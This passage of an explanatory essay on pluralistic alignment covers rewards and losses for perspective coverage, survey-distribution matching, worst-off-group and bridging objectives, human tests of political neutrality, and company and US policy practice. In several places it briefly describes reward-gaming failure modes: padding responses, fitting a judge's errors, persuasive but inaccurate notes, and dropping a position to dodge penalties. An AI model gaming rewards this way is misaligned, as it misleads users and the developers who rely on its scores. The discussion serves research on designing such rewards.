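| All three and a baseless fourth | 1 | 2.0 |

The popularity of a position doesn't affect the reward, so leaving out the rarest position lowers the reward as much as leaving out the most common. Suppose 10% of the starting model's responses cover all three positions and the rest take one position each, in the proportions 6:3:1. With β at 0.2, training to the optimum would raise the share of responses covering all three to about 94%.

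The last row shows a weakness in the reward, which penalises omissions but not unreasonable additions. A developer could subtract points for any perspective that matches nothing on the reference list, but this would also penalise any serious position that the list's compilers had overlooked.

Fu and colleagues tested the models on questions with 5 to more than 10 reference perspectives. The main score, on a scale of 0 to 100, is the average probability that a response expresses a reference perspective, as estimated by a separate model. A trained model with 3 billion parameters scored 46.7. The untrained version scored 27.2 when the prompt explicitly asked for several perspectives, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with the same kind of prompt. However, the training data and the test questions came from the same collection. On an adapted version of a benchmark built from people's own views, the trained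 model scored 0.359, up from 0.326 before training, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.441.

Removing the reward for distinct perspectives barely changed the main score, but the responses kept getting longer and more repetitive. The share of distinct perspectives in responses to the five-perspective questions fell from 97.7% to 91.4%. A reward for coverage alone can therefore encourage padding.

The reference perspectives came from ValuePrism, a dataset written by a language model and reviewed by people. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may favour the values of majority groups. Consensus bias can therefore enter through the reference perspectives, even though the reward treats them all equally.

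### A loss for matching a population

For distributional pluralism, a developer can compare the model's probabilities directly with survey results. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) trains a model to minimise

$$L=\sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)},$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $z$ and $q(z)$ is the share of respondents who chose it. The prompt describes the respondents' background, and the loss adds up these terms for every background in the data.

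The next table applies the loss to a population that divides 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

| Model's shares, in per cent | Loss |
|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 | 0 |
| 67, 33, 0 | 0.11 |
| 89, 10, 1 | 0.22 |
| 33, 33, 33 | 0.24 |
| 100, 0, 0 | 0.51 |

Treating the positions equally gives a slightly larger loss than the strong amplification in the third row. That ranking makes sense for predicting a survey, but not for deciding how much attention each position deserves. The loss is also small when the rarest position disappears, as in the second row. Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the formula would make the loss for that omission infinite.

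*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports that training of this kind improved results even on countries and questions left out of the training data. The training closed much of the gap between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, as it did for Llama 2.

But predicting the most common answer is a different skill from matching the proportions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* found that Modular Pluralism, a system that combines several models trained on different communities' texts, reduced single-answer errors from 72.7% to 55.6% but did poorly at matching the full distribution. On the 1914 question, a system that always picked the leading position would be right about which one leads but would leave 40% of the population unrepresented.

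A model may also state the right proportions but fail to sample from them. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to close this gap. On test prompts, adjusting the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, left an error of 0.25 on both tasks. Training reduced the error to 0.04 on one task and 0.03 on the other. The improvement extended to opinion questions whose prompts gave a country's answers.

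### Keeping other rewards from undoing the target

Developers rarely want a model only to imitate a survey. They also reward clear, accurate and helpful answers, and those rewards may favour one position. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* adds a target for the positions to the usual objective. With β still weighting divergence from the starting model, and a second coefficient κ weighting divergence from the target, the objective is

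$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\kappa D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Here $p$ is the model's distribution over positions and $q$ the developer's target. The best shares are a compromise:

$$p^*(z)\propto p_r(z)^{\beta/(\beta+\kappa)}\;q(z)^{\kappa/(\beta+\kappa)},$$

where $p_r$ is the distribution that the reward would produce without the target. The paper also proves that the target changes only how often each position appears. Among the answers that take a given position, the reward still favours the better ones.

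Suppose the reward is 1 for the majority position and 0 for the others, β is 0.2, and the starting shares and the target are both 60%, 30% and 10%. Without the target, the majority position's share rises to 99.6%. With the target, it rises to 95% when κ is 0.2, 80% when κ is 0.8, and 71% when κ is 1.8. No position included in the target disappears, however small β becomes. This guarantee is weak, though, because with κ at 0.2 the rarest position could still fall to about one answer in 900 as β approaches zero.

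In the practical version, a judge model places each response on a scale between two opposing stances, and training compares the pooled results from many prompts with the target. A model can therefore meet the target without varying its answer to any single question. If the target for ten territorial disputes were 60% support for the country in control and 40% for its rival, the model could always side with the country in control in six disputes and with the rival in the other four. The paper argues that pooling is more natural because users care about the mix of stances across questions, not across repeated answers to one question. But pooling doesn't prevent someone who asks about only one border from always getting the same side. In both settings of the preliminary test, the method moved the model's stances closer to the target while training increased a reward on another subject.

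### Answering from a named perspective

In steerable pluralism, the perspective is part of the input. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) defines the task as choosing the answer $a$ with the highest probability $p(a\mid d,s)$, where $s$ is a scenario and $d$ a perspective or social group. One of its datasets pairs 31,000 scenarios, such as stealing food to feed orphans, with values such as the right to life. The model must classify the value as supporting the action, opposing it or doing neither.

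A developer can train for this with the loss $-\log p(a_d\mid d,s)$, where $a_d$ is the answer labelled as faithful to $d$. The loss is 0.22 if the model gives the faithful answer a probability of 80%, and 2.30 if it gives it 10%. The developer decides how often each perspective appears in training. In the 1914 example, requests for the rarest position could make up a third of the data, and a model that always gave the majority position would be right only a third of the time.

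Naming a social group instead of a perspective reintroduces majority rule within that group, because the task becomes giving the group's majority view. For example, a model told to answer as a German historian would give the most common view among German historians and hide their disagreements. The roadmap warns that broad categories can lead to stereotypes.

Rewarding a model for taking one side can also damage its steerability. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* found this both with survey answers and in its main experiments, which trained models towards one end or the other of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism. The models also became less steerable on topics they had not been trained on. When they failed, it was usually because they could no longer tell which of two responses expressed the other view. Less often, they recognised the right response but didn't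 give it.

A short round of recognition training largely reversed this damage. It raised both recognition and steerability in the final Llama-3.1 models from near zero to over 90%, again without changing the default much. Some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks, because the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording. A verifier that repeatedly rejected one position on open questions might cause the same kind of damage, but these experiments used deliberately one-sided labels and did not test a verifier.

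### Averages, worst-off groups and bridges

The usual reward model is trained on everyone's preferences together. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that such a model learns an average. If group $u$ makes up a share $\eta_u$ of the annotators and prefers answer A to answer B with probability $p_u$, the model learns the probability $\sum_u\eta_u p_u$. They also derive a lower bound on the gap between the learned reward and a group's own reward. The bound is proportional to $1-\eta_u$, so with the other terms equal, it is more than twice as large for a 10% group as for a 60% group.

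In the demonstration, most annotators wanted film reviews with a positive tone, and a minority wanted concise ones. A model trained on the single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored concision.

Chakraborty and colleagues instead infer groups from the preference data and train a separate reward model for each. They then maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

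Suppose that three groups make up 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the population, and that each gives a reward of 1 to its own position and 0 to the others. Averaging their rewards gives the positions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which is the same as rewarding each position by its share of supporting sources. With β at 0.2, this moves the model's answers to about 89, 10 and 1 per cent. Maximising the worst-off group's reward moves them to one third each.

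The two methods also rank compromises differently. If a response that presents all three positions is worth 0.5 to every group, averaging ranks it below a response that presents only the majority position, which scores 0.6. The worst-off rule ranks it above the majority response, which is worth nothing to the other groups.

The worst-off rule gives even a small or misinformed group great influence. If one group of annotators denied a well-documented massacre, the objective would push the model to satisfy them. The rule therefore needs a separate way to exclude claims that the evidence refutes.

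Bridging rewards favour text that people who usually disagree both approve of. The best-known example is Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write notes that add context to misleading posts and other users rate them. As Li, De and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, the algorithm predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

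$$r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u\cdot f_n.$$

The first two terms describe how generous raters are in general and how generous this user is. The product $f_u\cdot f_n$ captures how much certain notes appeal to users with certain viewpoints. The note's helpfulness score, $i_n$, captures the remaining approval.

Suppose 80% of raters belong to one camp. That camp gives note A an average of 0.9 and the other camp gives it 0.1, while both camps give note B 0.7. Note A has the higher overall average, 0.74. In a simplified version of the algorithm, with a baseline of 0.5 and the camps at $f_u=1$ and $f_u=-1$, viewpoint explains all of A's support. A's helpfulness score is 0 and B's is 0.2, so B ranks higher.

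Li and colleagues propose using this score to train language models. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a note, and the predicted $i_n$ would be the reward. They warn that the language model could learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest also rewarding new approaches, but they did not train a model this way.

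Researchers at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine in 2024 as a way to find common ground in small groups. Participants write their opinions on a question, a language model drafts several group statements, and a reward model predicts how each participant would rank them. A voting method then selects a statement, the participants criticise it, and the language model revises it. The choice of voting method matters because many methods let a majority win without any support from the minority.

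### Tests with people

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people feel that a response represents their view. Each of 1,208 participants in the United States answered three of 60 questions on politics, religion, work and other subjects, rated eight models' responses from 1 to 5, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar views, and counted a viewpoint as covered if its group gave the response an average rating of at least 4.

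The eight models, released in late 2024 and the first half of 2025, covered 39% of viewpoints on average, and the best covered about 41%. Together they covered only 69%, counting every viewpoint that at least one model covered. The demanding threshold may explain some of the missing coverage, since people who share a view don't always agree on whether a text represents it.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared models' coverage with results from an earlier study of political slant. Among seven models, those with better coverage tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, but a bland response can plausibly seem neutral while leaving most people unrepresented.

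Gemini 2.5 Pro was used to predict each person's ratings so that testing would be cheaper. When its predictions replaced the human ratings of one model at a time, the resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the scores from human ratings. Its predictions of individual ratings were only slightly more accurate than the person's average rating of the other responses, with a typical error of 0.66 points compared with 0.70. It also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the best score on the political questions, though people had ranked that model seventh of eight. A developer who used such a judge as a reward could end up training a model to fit the judge's mistakes.

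*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral response by how much people on each side approve of it. The definition first excludes any response if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral response is the remaining one with the smallest difference in approval between the sides. The first step prevents a response that both sides dislike equally from counting as neutral.

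The researchers tested 1,600 responses on 20 American policy issues with 7,434 participants. Most prompts came from Reddit posts, some angry or one-sided. The balanced responses contained a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. For each kind of response, the table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1 and the percentage of issues on which it was the most neutral.

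| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Most neutral, % of issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
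| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60 |

Asking GPT-5.4 for balance raised conservative approval by 0.08 and lowered liberal approval by 0.03. On average, people approved of a balanced response only slightly less than one that argued for their own side, but the drop was large on some issues. Conservative approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberal approval fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to any mention of the other side.

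These results show whether people approve of a response, not whether it is accurate. The researchers studied disputes about values and left out factual ones, so they did not test whether people would approve of a balanced response when the evidence favours one side. They expect the need to satisfy opponents to discourage false claims, but it would not discourage a falsehood that both sides believe.

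Pluralism can also depend on what the prompt reveals about the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks people's online answers into separate claims and counts how many a model covers. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's belief. A test that uses only neutral prompts would therefore overstate how pluralistic a model is when users reveal their beliefs.

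### Company practice and the US rule

Companies have mostly aimed at political even-handedness, which is narrower than pluralism. In November 2025 Anthropic described using reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of character traits, one of which is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. It tests its models with pairs of prompts that request the same help, one written from each political side, and another model grades whether the two responses are equally helpful. Two equally vague responses could score well, so Anthropic also measures refusals and how often responses acknowledge opposing views.

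OpenAI's October 2025 account describes a measurement method in which a model grades answers for five faults, including expressing political opinions as the answering model's own, covering one side more fully than the other and refusing without good reason. Meta reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. But Llama 3.3 covered more viewpoints than Llama 4 Maverick in tests by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, so reducing a model's political lean does not necessarily improve its pluralism.

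Stray and colleagues criticise companies' evaluations for using opaque methods, considering only the American liberal-conservative divide and not asking people to rate the answers. Anthropic has published its test prompts and grading instructions, so the criticism of opaque methods applies less to its test.

A US executive order of July 2025 sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The truth-seeking principle requires models to prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing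 policies by March 2026.

The order prescribes no training method. A verifier that can report conflicting evidence fits the order's clause on uncertainty better than one that can only pass or fail a claim. The neutrality principle is harder to apply because the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and many people would dispute that description.

### False balance, the choice of window and hidden majorities

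Critics of Overton pluralism worry about false balance. The coverage reward used by Fu and colleagues risks this because it scores positions equally, regardless of the evidence for them. The roadmap suggests that a response should state each position's support or certainty, but notes that language models do this poorly.

Separating facts from values removes part of the problem. Stray and colleagues asked, for example, whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. Some participants still complained of false balance, and one rejected any suggestion that school vouchers have two sides. The dispute over vouchers is about policy, so such complaints don't reliably identify cases where the evidence is one-sided.

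Another objection is that somebody has to decide which positions are reasonable. A window based on Russian opinion about Crimea would differ from one based on Ukrainian opinion, and experts might exclude positions that many citizens hold. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers name the population a benchmark draws on and record who judged each perspective reasonable. Others can then challenge the choice, though it is still not neutral.

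Sampling can also exclude positions unintentionally. In the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, about 60 people answered each question. If 1% of the population holds a view, a random group of 60 has a 55% chance of including nobody who holds it. A position that few people hold but many specialists defend would often be missing. Interviews with specialists or a search of the scholarly literature could add it.

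Finally, weighting viewpoints by their number of supporters can bring back majority rule. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a version of their score with such weights. On the 1914 question, a response that covered only the 60% position would score 0.33 unweighted and 0.60 weighted, while one that covered only the other two would score 0.67 unweighted and 0.40 weighted. Training on the weighted score would therefore reward a model more for including the majority position than for including both minority positions.

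Equal weights make the score depend on how researchers divide the positions. If they split the view that Germany and Austria-Hungary were mainly responsible into one version for each country, the old majority would have two of the four positions, and so half the total weight. Reporting both scores shows how much a result depends on the weights, but a training reward has to use one score or a fixed mixture of the two.

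### Checking claims while leaving the choice open

A developer could apply a falsification-based signal to the factual claims behind each position and leave the choice between positions out of the reward. For a question with $m$ listed positions, a simple version is

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}c_k-\lambda n.$$

Here $c_k$ is 1 if the response presents position $k$ and the check has refuted none of the claims essential to that position. The response contains $n$ refuted claims in total, and λ sets the penalty for each.

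Suppose a response defends the view that Russia and France were mainly responsible for the First World War by claiming that Russia ordered general mobilisation before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. This is false, because Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July 1914 and Russia gave the order on 30 July. Defenders of the view can drop the claim and still argue that Russia's mobilisation turned a regional war into a general one. With λ at 0.1, the rewards would be as follows.

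| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| All three positions, with the date corrected | 1.00 |
| All three positions, with the false claim | 0.90 |
| The other two positions only | 0.67 |
| The majority position only | 0.33 |

Correcting the claim yields a higher reward than dropping the position, and a single mistake does not eliminate the whole reward. But if a model could not correct four errors in its case for one position, the penalty would total 0.4, and the model would get a higher reward by leaving that position out. Capping the penalty for each position below $1/m$ removes this incentive.

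The same rule limits false balance. Holocaust denial depends on claims that documents refute, so including it would earn no reward and incur a penalty. An answer that opposes euthanasia on moral grounds would lose points for misstating how often doctors perform it, but not for the principle that nobody may end a life.

The reward should fall only when a claim is refuted, not when it lacks evidence or sources conflict on it. Otherwise, positions with less documentation would receive lower rewards. The verifier would also have to recognise which statements express values, which is difficult because many words, such as "aggression" and "terrorism", combine a description with a judgement.

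This design combines parts that researchers have so far developed separately. Fu and colleagues reward coverage without checking facts, while Chen and colleagues and Xie and colleagues reward factuality but not coverage of rival positions. Before using the combination in training, developers could insert the same kinds of factual error into arguments for each position and compare how often the verifier catches them. If it caught more errors in arguments for the rare position, the reward would still favour the majority.
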